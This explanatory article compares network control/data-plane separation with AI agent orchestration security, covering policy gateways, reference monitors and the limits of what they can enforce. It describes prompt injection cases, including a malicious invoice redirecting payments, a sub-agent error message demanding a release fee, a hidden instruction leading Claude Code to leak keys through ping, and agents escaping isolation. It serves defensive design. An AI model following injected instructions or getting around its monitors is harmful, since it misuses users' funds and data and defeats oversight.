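# Separating the control plane from the data plane in multi-model AI orchestration

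## The two planes in networks and in AI orchestration

In computer networking, the control plane decides where traffic goes, and the data plane moves it. Network engineers have used this division for decades, and cloud providers adopted it for their own platforms. Since about 2025, builders of artificial intelligence (AI) systems have also applied it to software in which several AI models and tools share one job, such as answering customers or paying bills. Many of them claim that if the part that makes decisions is kept separate from the part that does the work, an error or attack in the working part cannot take over the whole system. How far this holds depends on what a given system actually separates, and people who write about AI use "control plane" for at least three different things.

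### One packet and three planes

A network carries data in packets, small blocks of bits that each begin with a header giving the sender's and receiver's addresses. Suppose an office laptop sends a packet to a file server. The packet arrives at a switch, a device with many ports, which compares the header with a table of rules. One rule says that packets for this server leave through port 4, so the switch sends the packet out through that port. It repeats this lookup for every packet that arrives. The part of the network that does this work is called the data plane, or forwarding plane.

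In many modern networks, the switch gets a rule like the one for port 4 in advance from a controller, a program that usually runs on a separate server. The controller keeps a map of the network, works out a route from laptop to server, and installs a matching rule in each switch along the way. When a cable fails, it works out another route and replaces the rules. *Software-Defined Networking (SDN)* (Haleplidis, Pentikousis and colleagues, 2015), a terminology document from the Internet Research Task Force, assigns this job to the control plane, which decides how devices should forward packets and sends them those decisions. Operators can also have the switch send a packet that matches no rule to the controller, which replies with a new rule.

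The management plane covers configuration, monitoring and maintenance, such as setting up a switch, entering the address of its controller and updating its software. It differs from the control plane in speed. Haleplidis and colleagues put control updates in the range of milliseconds and management changes at minutes, hours or even days. The two planes also differ in durability, since a route may last only a moment while a configuration setting survives a restart. Network engineers needed a good deal of discussion to draw this line, and central controllers have since blurred it, because management used to be centralized while control ran inside each device.

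Traditional routers and switches each contain their own control plane and agree on routes by exchanging messages with their neighbours. Software-defined networking (SDN) moves control out of the individual devices. Haleplidis and colleagues define it as an approach to programmable networks that separates control from forwarding through standardised interfaces. One prominent interface is OpenFlow, a protocol from Stanford University that a controller uses to fill the rule tables of switches. The controller is "logically centralized", meaning that it acts as a single controller but may run on several machines.

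The two planes are separated by function and may share a device. Control messages between traditional routers usually travel over the same cables as other traffic, until the forwarding plane recognises them and passes them to the control plane. A fixed format keeps control and data distinct. The switch matches on certain header fields and carries the rest of the packet without interpreting it, so a sentence in the body of an email cannot become a forwarding rule. Haleplidis and colleagues give lower complexity and faster innovation in both planes as the purpose of the separation, and do not mention security.

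### Models, agents and the programs around them

A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Repeated predictions produce an answer, a summary or code. The output is only text, so something else has to carry out any action it describes.

An agent is a language model that runs in a loop, choosing actions and carrying them out through tools. The program around the model, which developers call a harness, gives it a list of tools, such as a calendar or a bank's payment interface. The model writes a tool call, a structured request with the tool's name and the values to use. The harness runs the tool and adds the result to the text the model reads next. The model then writes another tool call or a final answer. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format that means developers don't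 have to build a separate connection for every pairing of agent and tool.

For bigger jobs, an orchestrator divides the work among several agents. The orchestrator described in *Kaer* (Mallick, Rose and colleagues, 2026) turns the user's request into a plan, an ordered sequence of subtasks with one agent for each. Each subtask consists of the agent, the capabilities it may use, an instruction in plain language, and any outputs it needs from earlier subtasks. After each step, the orchestrator either moves on or replans, replacing the remaining steps. The orchestrator is often a language model, though it need not be. *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) also describes systems in which the agents take turns in a fixed order.

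A router only decides which model answers a query. Strong models cost more, so an operator who sends everything to the strongest one overpays for the easy questions. *Rerouting LLM Routers* (Shafran, Schuster and colleagues, 2025) describes the common design, in which a small trained classifier gives each query *x* a difficulty score *S(x)*. Queries that score below a threshold τ go to the cheap model, and the rest go to the expensive one. Operators tune τ so that only a chosen share of queries reaches the expensive model. Other routers try the cheapest model first and move up in price until an answer looks good enough. One commercial service advertised cost reductions of up to 98%.

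All these parts may have to read text from untrusted sources, which exposes them to prompt injection, where a model wrongly treats text in a document, web page or tool result as an instruction. *SPA* (2026), a proposal for securing long-running agents, distinguishes direct injection, in which the attacker types into the prompt, from indirect injection, in which the attacker plants text in an email, web page or file that the agent reads later. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) points out that a model only predicts the next token, with no internal distinction between data and instructions, and warns that the problem may never be fully fixed.

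### A system that pays invoices

A company might use such a system to handle its incoming invoices. Suppliers email their bills, but anyone who knows the address can send one. A router looks at each document and picks a model for it, a cheap one for a single page and a stronger one for forty pages of line items. An orchestrator, itself a language model, plans the steps of reading the invoice, comparing it with the order and paying it. A reader model extracts the vendor's name, the amount and the account number from the document. A payment agent puts those values into a call to the bank tool.

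Before reaching the bank, the call goes through a gateway, ordinary code that checks each payment against two rules. The receiving account must belong to a vendor on the company's list, and the day's payments, including this one, must not exceed $5,000. If a listed paper supplier bills $1,200 in the morning, the payment passes and leaves $3,800 for the rest of the day. A $4,000 bill in the afternoon then fails, even from a listed vendor. The finance department maintains the list and the limit, and no agent can edit either.

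Only the gateway holds the credentials for the bank account. *KedgeFlow* (He and Yu, 2026) proposes the same arrangement for company agents in general. The agent proposes an action, a trusted controller approves or rejects it, and a gateway with the credentials carries it out. The paper's reason is that a login proves only who sent a request. If an attacker took control of an agent that had its own bank credentials, the agent could do damage under a valid login.

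The invoice comes from outside, so the company has no reason to trust it, but the system needs the amount and due date it contains. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), a classification of prompt injection attacks, describes this trade-off, in which blocking all influence from untrusted sources can also block information that the task requires. An attacker also doesn't have to insert an instruction. In an example from *SPA*, the plan runs exactly as the user intended, and only the destination account comes from the attacker. Here the gateway would stop that payment because the account is not on the list. It would allow an inflated bill from a listed vendor, as long as the day's total stayed within $5,000.

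### Three meanings of "control plane"

Published work supports calling any of three parts of this system the control plane.

| Meaning | What it settles | In the invoice system | The matching "data plane" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing layer | Which model or agent acts next | The router and the orchestrator | The reader model and the payment agent |
| Policy layer | Which actions may happen | The vendor list, the daily limit and the software that maintains them | Everything that the rules govern, the orchestrator included |
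| Instruction channel | Which text a model should follow | The company's directions to each model | The text of the invoices |

Shafran and colleagues use "control plane" to mean whatever orchestrates the use of one or more language models. It may choose which model receives a query, write new queries, or merge several answers. They say they took the term from networking, and this routing layer is the closest counterpart to the SDN controller, since both decide where work goes next. But an SDN controller computes routes from a map of the network, whereas a model router decides by reading the query, which a stranger may have written. A language model can also serve as the entire control plane, and orchestrators are often built this way. Shafran and colleagues therefore treat "control plane integrity", roughly the requirement that hostile queries cannot subvert these decisions, as a separate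 safety problem.

In *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem*, Tran, Dhesi and colleagues (2026) use "control plane" differently, to mean the part of the system that writes and distributes security policies, out of the agents' reach. Each agent has a sidecar, a proxy that intercepts whatever the agent tries to do and then allows it, removes sensitive parts, refuses it or asks a human. They acknowledge borrowing from Ethane, a 2007 design for company networks in which a central controller set the rules for simple switches. In the invoice system, the gateway corresponds to the switch and the vendor list to its rule table. Under this usage, the orchestrator belongs to the governed side, along with everything else that might go wrong, even though it makes many decisions.

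The policy layer usually excludes language models because its value lies in giving the same answer to the same request. In *Model-Native Computing Architecture*, Lin, Pao and colleagues (2026) separate a "deterministic control plane" of permissions, approvals and logs from a "probabilistic execution plane", the model, whose output can differ between runs. They propose this split partly to settle a disagreement about where the model belongs. Some designers treat it as the kernel, the core of an operating system, which manages everything else, while others treat it as a processor that a separate layer has to govern. Designers who see the model as the kernel will find it natural to let it make control decisions.

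Even people who want fixed rules need the word "usually", because some decisions depend on context that no list of rules can cover. Tran and colleagues give the example of medical details, which are appropriate in a health application but a violation if they reach a restaurant-booking service. For such requests, their sidecar contains a "semantic engine", and the control plane specifies which models may do the evaluating. A language model that decides whether another model's action should go ahead is called a judge model. Tran and colleagues concede that an attacker could manipulate the context given to the engine to get approval for a request that should have been denied under the policy.

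The instruction channel is text rather than a component. Krakauer and Schaad (2026) write in *Where Does MCP Security End?* that MCP blends the control plane and the data plane into a single channel of natural language. In this usage, the control plane is the text a model should follow, and the data plane is the text it should only process. Tool descriptions, documents and tool results land in the same text as the instructions that govern the agent, so any of them may work as an instruction. The reader model receives the company's direction to extract three values and the stranger's invoice as one text. The payment agent has the same problem, because it receives the orchestrator's instruction together with the reader's output, part of which came from the invoice.

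Krakauer and Schaad sort ten known MCP weaknesses by where they could be repaired, and conclude that no single tool server or gateway can fix those rooted in the mixed channel. They then tested their scheme on a working file-transfer server for businesses. The controls they expected to hold did so, while those against the mixed channel failed. This was a single case study without controlled experiments, but it fits the NCSC's account of what happens inside a model. Schneier (2024), in *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity*, compares the problem to the old telephone network, where callers could whistle commands down the line until the industry moved commands to a separate channel in the 1980s. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that something outside the model has to enforce the separation, because the model cannot.

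A system can have one of these separations without the others. The invoice system separates its policy layer, since no agent can change the list or the limit. But its instruction channel has no separation, and its routing layer is a language model that reads what other models return. If a vendor advertised this system as separating the control plane from the data plane, that would be true of the gateway, but buyers still would not know whether a sentence in an invoice could change the orchestrator's plan.

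Writers on AI orchestration use "control plane" to mean different things. In IBM's *What is an agent control plane?*, one control plane routes requests, coordinates agents and enforces permissions, while the agents sit in a data plane below. *Brain API* (2026) also puts request interpretation and planning in the control plane, alongside the policy engine, which checks requests against rules. If a language model does the interpreting, outside text enters the same plane as the rules. Reavis (2026), in *Securing the Agentic Control Plane*, extends the term to identity, authorization, orchestration, runtime behaviour and trust, and *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) applies it to the harness of a single agent. In AWS's guidance, *Employing control planes in agentic environments*, the control plane configures agents, signs up customers and meters their usage, most of which a network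 engineer would call management.

The meaning of "data plane" also varies. In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), the data plane enforces decisions about which company data an action may touch, which most other texts would call control. In *Separating Control and Data Planes for Safe Agentic Browsing*, Pupneja contrasts the actions that an agent can authorize with the content that it processes, so one half of the pair comes from the policy layer and the other from the instruction channel. These differences matter little in a product description but a good deal in an argument about safety, because readers can take evidence for one kind of separation as evidence for another.

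### When a sub-agent reports an error

An example shows how much the meanings of the two planes differ between networks and AI orchestration. A reader model is working as a sub-agent, an agent that works under an orchestrator, and fails to open an attachment. It reports that the file is locked and that the sender will supply a key once a $900 release fee reaches a specified account. The orchestrator has to decide whether to change its plan, and it is unclear whether the message is data or control.

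Triedman and colleagues distinguish data, the content that agents produce, from metadata such as status reports, error messages and progress updates. They warn that metadata can influence what a system does next even when the content is secure. For the routing layer, the message is an input to control because it affects which agent acts next. For the policy layer, it is data. The gateway never reads it, and if the orchestrator orders the $900 payment, the gateway refuses because the account is not on the list. On the instruction channel, the orchestrator should treat the message as data to weigh, but a model may follow it as an instruction because it is written in sentences. Whether the message acts as control depends on what it can change, however it is labeled, and in this system it can change the plan.

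An SDN controller also depends on reports from the data plane, so such reports are not a defect in themselves. If a switch reports that port 4 is down, the controller finds another route. Without the report, it would keep routing packets over a dead cable. But the port report can hold little more than the port and its state, while the reader's error message can hold any text, including a sentence the reader copied from a stranger's invoice.

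Mallick and colleagues base their remedy on that difference. In Kaer, a failing agent picks the reason for its failure from a fixed list. The planner receives that reason and a set of permitted repairs, but no other text from the agent during replanning. The new plan must then satisfy preset policies before it runs. A hostile agent can still influence the plan, but only through the reason it picks and the repairs permitted for that reason. The reader in the invoice system could report an unreadable file, but it could not tell the orchestrator about the release fee. The orchestrator might then try a different reader or pass the invoice to a person.

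Mallick and colleagues tested this with two OpenAI models on their own benchmark of simulated tasks, which force the orchestrator to replan while a malicious agent tries to exploit the replanning. Kaer blocked 92.3% of the attacks with GPT-5.6 Sol and 88.0% with GPT-5.6 Terra, against 35.0% and 47.8% for Magentic-One, an orchestrator without such protection. ControlValve, an earlier defence that confines replanning to a policy fixed at the outset, blocked 69.8% and 80.4%. Kaer also finished more of the ordinary tasks than ControlValve, about 65% with either model against 54.3% and 34.3%. Narrowing the error channel therefore reduces task completion less than one might expect, though the fixed list did limit Kaer somewhat on certain tasks. Most of the attacks that still succeeded went through the agents' ordinary outputs. In the invoice system, such an attack would be a false amount in an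 otherwise normal answer from the reader, with no error report.

A fixed list also doesn't ensure that a report is true, even when there is no attacker. *Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust* (2026) describes worker agents that translate code and report one of five statuses, including BLOCKED, DONE and ERROR. The status may not match what the worker achieved, usually because the model hallucinated. Similarly, a reader model that marks a legible invoice as unreadable can delay a payment or send the job to a more expensive model, even if it passes on no free text.

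## The argument that separation gives a guarantee

The gateway in the invoice system blocks any payment to an unlisted account, regardless of which model requested it or what text led to the request. Many builders generalise from cases like this to agents as a whole. Google Cloud describes a user who wants an agent to set up a virtual machine, and a prompt injection that redirects the agent to delete all the databases. A policy engine outside the model would block the deletion because it breaks the engine's rules. *ConfGuard* (2026), a proposal for agents that look after industrial machinery, calls a deterministic policy outside the model the dominant defence pattern. This pattern is appealing because it doesn't require anyone to prove that a language model is immune to manipulation. The reasoning behind it has five premises.

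### The five premises

1. Every protected action passes the monitor, and an action that the monitor refuses does not happen.
2. The agents cannot alter the monitor or its rules.
3. The monitor applies the rules correctly.
4. The facts on which it decides are true.
5. The rules express what people want.

The monitor is the component that checks actions against the rules. In the invoice system, the monitor is the gateway, and the protected actions are payments. The facts include the account number in the request, the accounts of the listed vendors and the sum already paid that day.

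Suppose premises 1 to 4 hold and a forbidden payment goes through anyway. By premise 1, the gateway checked that payment and allowed it. By premise 2, the gateway and its rules were still the ones the company had installed. By premise 4, it had the right account and the right total, and by premise 3, it applied the rules to them correctly. But then it would have refused the payment, so the payment cannot have gone through. This reasoning doesn't refer to the model, so the conclusion is the same for a model that obeys an injected instruction, misreads a digit or has picked up a bad goal in training.

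*Trident* (2026), a security architecture for agents, contains a theorem of this form. Every call that the agent executes passes a "root policy", provided that certain assumptions hold. These include complete mediation (premise 1), a root policy that does not change (premise 2), accurate descriptions of the tools (part of premise 4) and a trustworthy gateway for human approvals. None of them concerns whether the root policy is good, so the theorem cannot show that the permitted calls are harmless. For example, a gateway that allowed every call would meet the first four premises and still make any payment requested. A claim about safety also requires premise 5.

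The guarantee holds "whatever the model does" only if premises 1 and 2 survive everything the agent can try, and an agent that can write and run code may find a second route to the bank or a bug in the gateway. Premise 4 can also make the guarantee depend on a model again. If the company added a rule that each invoice must match an order, and the gateway relied on the reader model to report the match, a manipulated reader could get a forbidden payment approved. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) makes a similar distinction for an assistant that handles email and payments. Exact code can check a cap on transfers, but a rule against emailing personal information to unapproved recipients depends on recognising personal information, which only a fallible judge can do. For rules of that kind, Ray offers statistical bounds on the errors instead of a guarantee.

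### From hostile users to untrusted models

The idea comes from the US Air Force, which in the early 1970s wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Some of them could write and run their own programs. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, Anderson (1972) assumed that such a user might be hostile and proposed a reference monitor, which checks every reference a program makes to data, devices or other programs against a list of what its user may do. Anderson set three requirements for the monitor: the system must always invoke it, it must be tamper-proof, and it must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. The first two are premises 1 and 2. The third lets people check whether premise 3 is true.

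Anderson's example of failure was GCOS III, a commercial Honeywell operating system. The hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory. But for input and output the program called the operating system's supervisor, most of which ran without that check, so the system did not always invoke the monitor. If the supervisor was counted as part of the monitor, the monitor ran to 200,000 or 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse, and testers had already broken into it. Anderson did not expect much from more testing of that sort. No team of friendly attackers was known to have failed at the time, and a failure would have shown only that the system's security was unknown.

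In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder used the term complete mediation for the principle that a system must check every access to every object. They applied it to startup, recovery and maintenance as well as normal running, and they were wary of systems that remember earlier approvals. A gateway that remembered approving the paper supplier in the morning might keep paying it after the finance department removed it from the approved list at noon. They also wanted protection code to be small, because people rarely attempt forbidden actions in normal use and so rarely notice when the system allows them. They wanted systems to refuse access by default, because a genuine vendor missing from a list of permitted accounts will complain, whereas nobody will complain about a fraudster missing from a list of banned ones.

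*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, NVIDIA, three American universities and elsewhere, argues that an agent system should treat its model like a hostile user and not trust it, just as an operating system does not trust the programs it runs. In the paper's threat model, the attacker controls some of what the agent reads, such as web pages, documents or tool results, and wants the agent to misuse its access, for instance by sending out private files. The attacker does not need to see inside the model and has not broken into the trusted computing base, which is everything that must work correctly for the security claim to hold.

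The trusted computing base contains the host operating system, the sandbox that isolates the agent, the policy and the reference monitor. In the invoice system it would also include the clock behind the daily limit and the software the finance department uses to edit the vendor list. The model is outside the trusted base, and the paper assumes nothing about its behaviour. The model may be easy to deceive, have a backdoor, or have bad objectives from training. It may also attack the trusted base directly, and the paper discusses an incident in which OpenAI's own agents got around their isolation. The paper doesn't count an attempt as a violation if the monitor blocks the forbidden action before it happens.

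The case against relying on the model itself is mostly historical. Attackers repeatedly got past the defences that researchers built into image classifiers, and they have since done the same with language models without much extra effort. The paper also objects to using a language model as the monitor, because nobody can specify exactly which actions it will refuse and so nobody can verify that it refuses the right ones. Robust models still help because they reduce the load on the other defences. *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents* (Díaz and Olive, 2025) likewise recommends combining deterministic controls with defences that use a model's reasoning.

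### Three advantages of explicit policies

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that explicit policies have three advantages over trusting a model's behaviour. They are interpretable, because the system can explain a refusal by citing the rule behind it, such as that the account is not on the list of permitted accounts. They are analysable, because people can check the policy and the code that enforces it against a specification, as well as trying known attacks. Finally, people can tighten them monotonically. If the meaning of the rules and their enforcement stay the same, narrowing the set of permitted actions never allows an action that was previously excluded. In contrast, retraining a model to resist one attack does not guarantee that it will still resist the others it resisted before.

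Recent systems partly support the claim about analysis. *Tether* (2026) describes a monitor for agents that work through a command line, with a policy engine that its developers verified in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. Because the text of a command often doesn't show what it will do, Tether first runs each command on a temporary copy of the file system, records its effects and applies the policy to them. *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) describes a system that also checks every call, using a core whose functions have Lean proofs. But the proofs don't cover the compiler, the tools, or the Python code that translates the policy and passes calls to the core. They establish premise 3 only for the core, so the company still has to trust the rest.

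When permissions can run out, tightening one can allow a sequence of actions that the monitor used to refuse. An example from Shivakumar and colleagues, taken in reverse, shows how. A monitor searches two permissions in order. The first allows a single deletion of either file A or file B, and the second allows a single deletion of A. An agent that deletes A uses up the first permission, so the monitor then refuses to let it delete B. If someone narrows the first permission to B alone, deleting A uses the second permission instead, and the agent can then delete B as well. The monotonicity claim still holds, because it concerns the set of things an agent may do and not the wording of the rules. But people can no longer tell from the wording alone whether a change has made the system stricter.

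### What a monitor can enforce by watching and halting

Even a perfect monitor can enforce only some kinds of rule. Fred Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) established a limit for monitors that watch a program step by step and halt it when the next step would break the policy. Each execution, or run, is a sequence of steps that may be finite or infinite. The monitor sees a single run, and only its past, so any policy it enforces must meet three conditions:

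- The policy judges each run by itself. If *S* is the set of runs that a system can produce, the system complies exactly when every run σ in *S* passes some test *p*(σ).
- Nothing that happens later can repair a bad beginning. If a finite run τ fails the test, so does every run that begins with τ. The monitor cannot let τ pass in the hope of a repair, because the program might stop there.
- Every violation shows up after finitely many steps. If σ fails the test, so does some finite beginning of σ.

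Policies that meet these conditions are safety properties, which state that a certain bad thing never happens. "No payment to an unlisted account" is one, because a run breaks the rule at a definite step and no later step can undo the violation. Safety properties can also depend on history, as in Schneider's example of a rule that forbids sending messages after reading a file. The monitor needs only two states, one before the first read and one after it, and it blocks messages in the second. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a monitor for agents with the same kind of memory, which can take away a tool once the agent has read untrusted text.

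A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, for example that the company eventually pays every valid invoice. No monitor of this kind can enforce such a property. However long an invoice has waited, the company could still pay it later, so the monitor can never declare a violation, and halting the system would only prevent the payment. Ray proves a version of this for gates that allow or block an agent's tool calls, using the rule that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment. The gate cannot take back a payment once it is sent. If the gate blocks the payment, it also disrupts the runs in which the confirmation would have followed.

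Adding a deadline does not make the rule about invoices enforceable. "Paid within thirty days" is a safety property, because the rule has provably been broken if day thirty-one arrives without a payment. But a monitor works by preventing the next step, and it cannot prevent day thirty-one. Schneider makes this point about limits on waiting times. The theorem therefore holds in only one direction. Every policy that such a monitor can enforce is a safety property, but it cannot enforce every safety property. A system can also meet this sort of guarantee and still be useless. A gateway that refused all payments would never break a prohibition, but the company would soon lose its suppliers.

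### Ten payments of $450

A rule that applies to each payment separately can miss fraud that a monitor with a record of earlier payments can stop. Suppose the company replaces its daily limit with a limit of $500 per payment. The gateway refuses a fraudulent bill for $4,500. If the fraudster splits the bill into ten payments of $450, all ten go through because each is under the limit.

To limit the sum, the gateway must keep a running total. Let *s* be the amount already paid today, *v* the payment requested and *L* the daily limit. The gateway allows the payment only if *s* + *v* ≤ *L*, and then adds *v* to *s*. Since *s* starts the day at zero and no permitted payment raises it above *L*, the total never exceeds *L*, however anyone divides the bills. With the original limit of $5,000, eleven payments of $450 bring the total to $4,950, and the gateway refuses the twelfth. That caps the loss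 but still lets the ten payments through. A separate total for each vendor, with a limit of $500 a day, would stop the second payment.

The running total is reliable only under certain conditions. Ray's version keeps one total per recipient and day, so it needs a trusted clock. Shivakumar and colleagues prove their results for calls handled one at a time. If the company had paid out $3,000 and two requests for $1,500 arrived together, a gateway that didn't handle them in turn might check both against $3,000 and let the total reach $6,000. Their monitor also deducts each payment from the allowance before the tool runs, so a failed payment still counts against the allowance. This may delay a genuine bill, but it prevents an agent from gaining extra payments by provoking errors.

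In *Local Allow, Global Deny*, Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026) measured how much such a memory helps. They gave agents a calendar task in which the user had consented to a limited total amount of disclosure. With no guard beyond basic permissions, an agent built on the open model Qwen3-30B exceeded that limit in 22 of 60 runs, although each action was permissible by itself. With a guard that compared each action with the declared purpose, it still exceeded the limit in 20 of 60 runs. A guard that tracked cumulative disclosure prevented all of these failures and blocked none of the 120 harmless control runs. Another model, Gemma-4, never exceeded the limit even without a guard, so how often the gap leads to harm depends on the model.

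### Leaks that no single run reveals

A longer memory is not enough for information flow, which concerns what an observer can infer, because a leak may show only when two runs are compared. Pandey and colleagues describe a scheduling assistant that may share when its user is free, but not why the user is busy. In one run, a busy slot holds an ordinary meeting, and the assistant offers slot 10. In another, the same slots are free, but the busy one holds a confidential interview, and the assistant offers slot 11. Each offer is fine by itself, but if the assistant regularly behaves this way, someone who knows its habits can infer from an offer of slot 11 that the user has an interview.

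Schneider gives the general reason. Whether information flows from *x* to *y* depends partly on the values that *y* takes in other possible runs, so no test of individual runs can express the rule. Restricting the assistant further can therefore make it reveal more. Suppose the assistant might offer either slot regardless of why the busy slot is taken, so that its choice reveals nothing. If someone then forbids it to offer slot 10 on days with an interview, it can do strictly less than before, but the recipient can now infer from an offer of slot 10 that there is no interview.

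Pandey and colleagues prove that a monitor that sees one run at a time and never raises a false alarm detects none of these leaks, however capable it is. They also tested nine language models as judges. When the judges saw the scheduling runs one action at a time, eight never blocked anything, and the ninth did so in 3 of 30 trials, about as often as it blocked harmless runs. All nine blocked an openly forbidden transfer of data every time, so they were not lenient in general. When the researchers showed them both runs together, eight of the models found the leak in all 30 trials, and Llama-4-Maverick found it in 17.

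A designer can enforce a stricter rule in place of the real one, such as no messages after reading the private calendar. Schneider notes that monitors said to prevent information flow all work this way, and that they therefore block some harmless messages. Tracking labels on data makes the substitute rule less crude. The designer can also give the assistant only the list of free slots, so that it has no secret to leak. Pandey and colleagues found no leak in 80 audited runs of Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model, on the scheduling task. But they attribute this to the model's good behaviour, and the argument from premises 1 to 4 was supposed to make relying on that unnecessary.

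### Harm within the rules

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* analyses eleven real attacks and finds a failure of information flow in every one. Ordinary rules about single runs could have stopped some of them. In one case, a hidden instruction in a code file led Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to read secret keys and then run ping, a command that tests network connections. Anthropic had required human approval for many commands that could send data to unknown domains, but not for ping. Ping triggered a domain name lookup, which carried the keys to the attacker. Schneider had warned that a rule against sending must cover every way to send, including those "buried deep within the bowels of the target". The check worked as its developers had set it up, but the rule was wrong, so the failure belongs to premise 5.

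Writing a policy that captures what people want can take several attempts, even for a small task. Shivakumar and colleagues wanted an agent to send the public part of a private report to a colleague, Alice, once. A policy that allowed one message with public content to Alice's address would also let the agent send her unrelated public text. They added a rule that the text must come from the tool that strips out confidential fields. But an attacker's document could go through that tool too, so they also had to require that the tool's input be the report. The monitor would have enforced each version correctly. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* acknowledges that enforcement does not show that a policy captures what people intended, and treats reliably translating plain-language wishes into rules as an open problem.

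Even carefully written rules can't prevent some harms, because the harmful action looks the same as a proper one. Suppose a listed vendor bills $1,200 for paper it never delivered, and the payment goes to a listed account and is within the limit. The company could make the gateway require a signed delivery note, but then the guarantee depends on whoever signs it. ConfGuard's monitor makes a comparable check for machinery, rejecting values from any source that don't fit a calibrated physical model of the equipment. An accounting equivalent might catch a bill for ten times the vendor's usual amount, but it would pass a false bill of ordinary size. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of specification, verification and enforcement methods, describes a similar gap between the safety of single actions, which most systems verify, and the safety of a whole task. No current system closes this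 gap reliably at scale.

An agent can also do harm without attempting any protected action. If the reader model gives the finance director a false answer that a contract has no penalty for late payment, the director may decide to pay late. The gateway receives no request that it could refuse. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* does not try to eliminate hallucination, flattery or deception by models. The company could treat every answer to staff as a protected action and send it through the monitor. But to catch this error, the monitor would have to interpret the contract, and the obvious way to do that is with another language model, which would then be part of the trusted computing base.

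## Central policy in software-defined networks and its transfer to agents

Company networks had the problem behind premises 1 and 2 long before AI agents existed. In the mid-2000s, administrators at a typical company set access rules by hand on each firewall, router and switch. A firewall checked only the traffic that went through it, so an attacker who got past it could move freely inside the network. Two designs from Stanford University replaced these scattered rules with one central policy that every switch enforced. Tran and colleagues base their proposal for agents on these designs, and engineers have had almost twenty years to find their limits.

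### SANE, a network closed by default

*SANE* (Casado, Garfinkel and colleagues, 2006) describes a network in which a newly connected computer can reach only a central server called the domain controller. A user logs in there and asks for a service by name, such as a colleague's music server. If the service's access list includes the user, the controller returns a capability, which here means an encrypted route through the network. The user's computer attaches the capability to every packet it sends. Each switch decrypts its own layer of the route to find the next hop, then passes the packet on. Forging a capability requires the keys that the controller shares with the switches. A capability expires after a few minutes, and the controller can revoke it sooner.

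The design aims to have a single trusted component. The switches never learn the layout of the network, and they do so little that an attacker gains little by taking one over. But an attacker who compromises a domain controller gains total control. Casado and colleagues sketch a way to split the secret key among several controllers so that two must cooperate on every capability. Their prototype, which seven workstations in their own office used for a month, had only one controller.

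They also relied on the fact that most office machines contact "a predictable handful of local services" such as mail, printers and file servers. An administrator can therefore write short, strict rules without stopping anyone's work.

### One connection in Ethane, step by step

SANE required new equipment throughout the network and changes to the computers on it. A year later, Casado, Freedman and colleagues (2007), in *Ethane*, removed both obstacles. Ordinary computers could join unchanged, and a company could replace its switches one at a time. Permission no longer travelled inside the packet. Instead, the controller wrote it into the tables of the switches. For Bob, who wants to open a file server from his laptop, the process has six steps:

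1. **Registration.** An administrator enters every switch, computer and user in the controller's database, together with the means of identifying each. In the simplest case these are a certificate for the switch, a hardware address for the laptop and a password for Bob.
2. **Joining.** Bob plugs in the laptop. The nearest switch has no rule for its packets, so it sends them to the controller and adds the number of the port they came from. The controller checks the hardware address and assigns the laptop a network address. When Bob opens a browser, he gets a login page. From then on, the controller can attribute packets from that port to this laptop and to Bob.
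3. **The first packet.** Bob's laptop opens a connection to the file server. The packet matches nothing in the switch's table, so the switch sends this one to the controller too.
4. **The decision.** The controller compares the new flow with its policy. A flow is a series of packets with the same addresses and port numbers. The controller can allow it, deny it, or require it to pass through a checkpoint such as a proxy.
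5. **The rule.** If the policy allows the flow, the controller works out a route, adds a matching entry to every switch along it, and returns the packet to the first switch.
6. **Later packets.** These match the new entry, and the switches forward them without asking the controller. The entry disappears when the flow goes quiet or when the controller revokes it, for example because Bob has lost a privilege.

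The switch checks every packet against its flow table, but the controller decides only once per flow, so each table entry is a remembered approval of the kind that worried Saltzer and Schroeder. Ethane handles this by revoking approvals, which works as long as the controller learns that something has changed. Casado and colleagues admit that the controller sometimes cannot reliably detect that a user has left, and must then wait for a timeout or for the user to appear at another port.

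### The Stanford deployment and its shortcomings

Ethane ran for four months in Stanford's computer science department, with more than 300 registered computers, 19 switches and a policy file of 132 lines. To write that file, Casado and colleagues collected the existing rules from firewalls, routers and individual machines, and found many that no longer matched anything on the network. They could then add a user or block a connection by editing one file. The controller, an ordinary PC, usually received 30 to 40 requests for new flows per second, with a peak of 750. In tests it handled up to 11,000 per second, each in less than 1.5 milliseconds, so the researchers estimated that one controller could manage over 20,000 computers. They measured speed and recovery from failures, but did not test the deployment against attackers. In 2017 the networking conference SIGCOMM gave Casado and colleagues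 its Test of Time award for having "ushered in the age of Software-Defined Networking".

A central policy is only as strict as its default, and Ethane's switches enforce a permissive default as well as a strict one. As generally described, Ethane forbids any communication without explicit permission. But the paper's sample policy, adapted from the one at Stanford, ends with a rule that allows every flow the earlier rules did not cover.

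One shortcoming the paper lists is relaying through a permitted computer. If A may talk to B but not to C, and B may talk to C, then B can pass A's messages on to C. The controller detects only two permitted flows. Casado and colleagues write that Ethane "has to trust end-hosts not to relay traffic", and they expect a solution to need changes to the computers' operating systems.

Ethane also inferred what users were doing from port numbers, assuming that port 80 carried web pages and port 25 carried email. Any two programs can use port 80 for something else, and many harmless ones do because firewalls usually leave it open. As a stopgap, the Stanford network sent some traffic through application-aware proxies. Two machines on the same switch port could also impersonate each other, and if several users shared a machine, Ethane applied the least restrictive of their permissions to all of them.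 Broadcasts, which computers send to find a printer or an address, were another problem because they made up more than 90% of flows and a malicious one could reach every machine.

### Checking every possible packet

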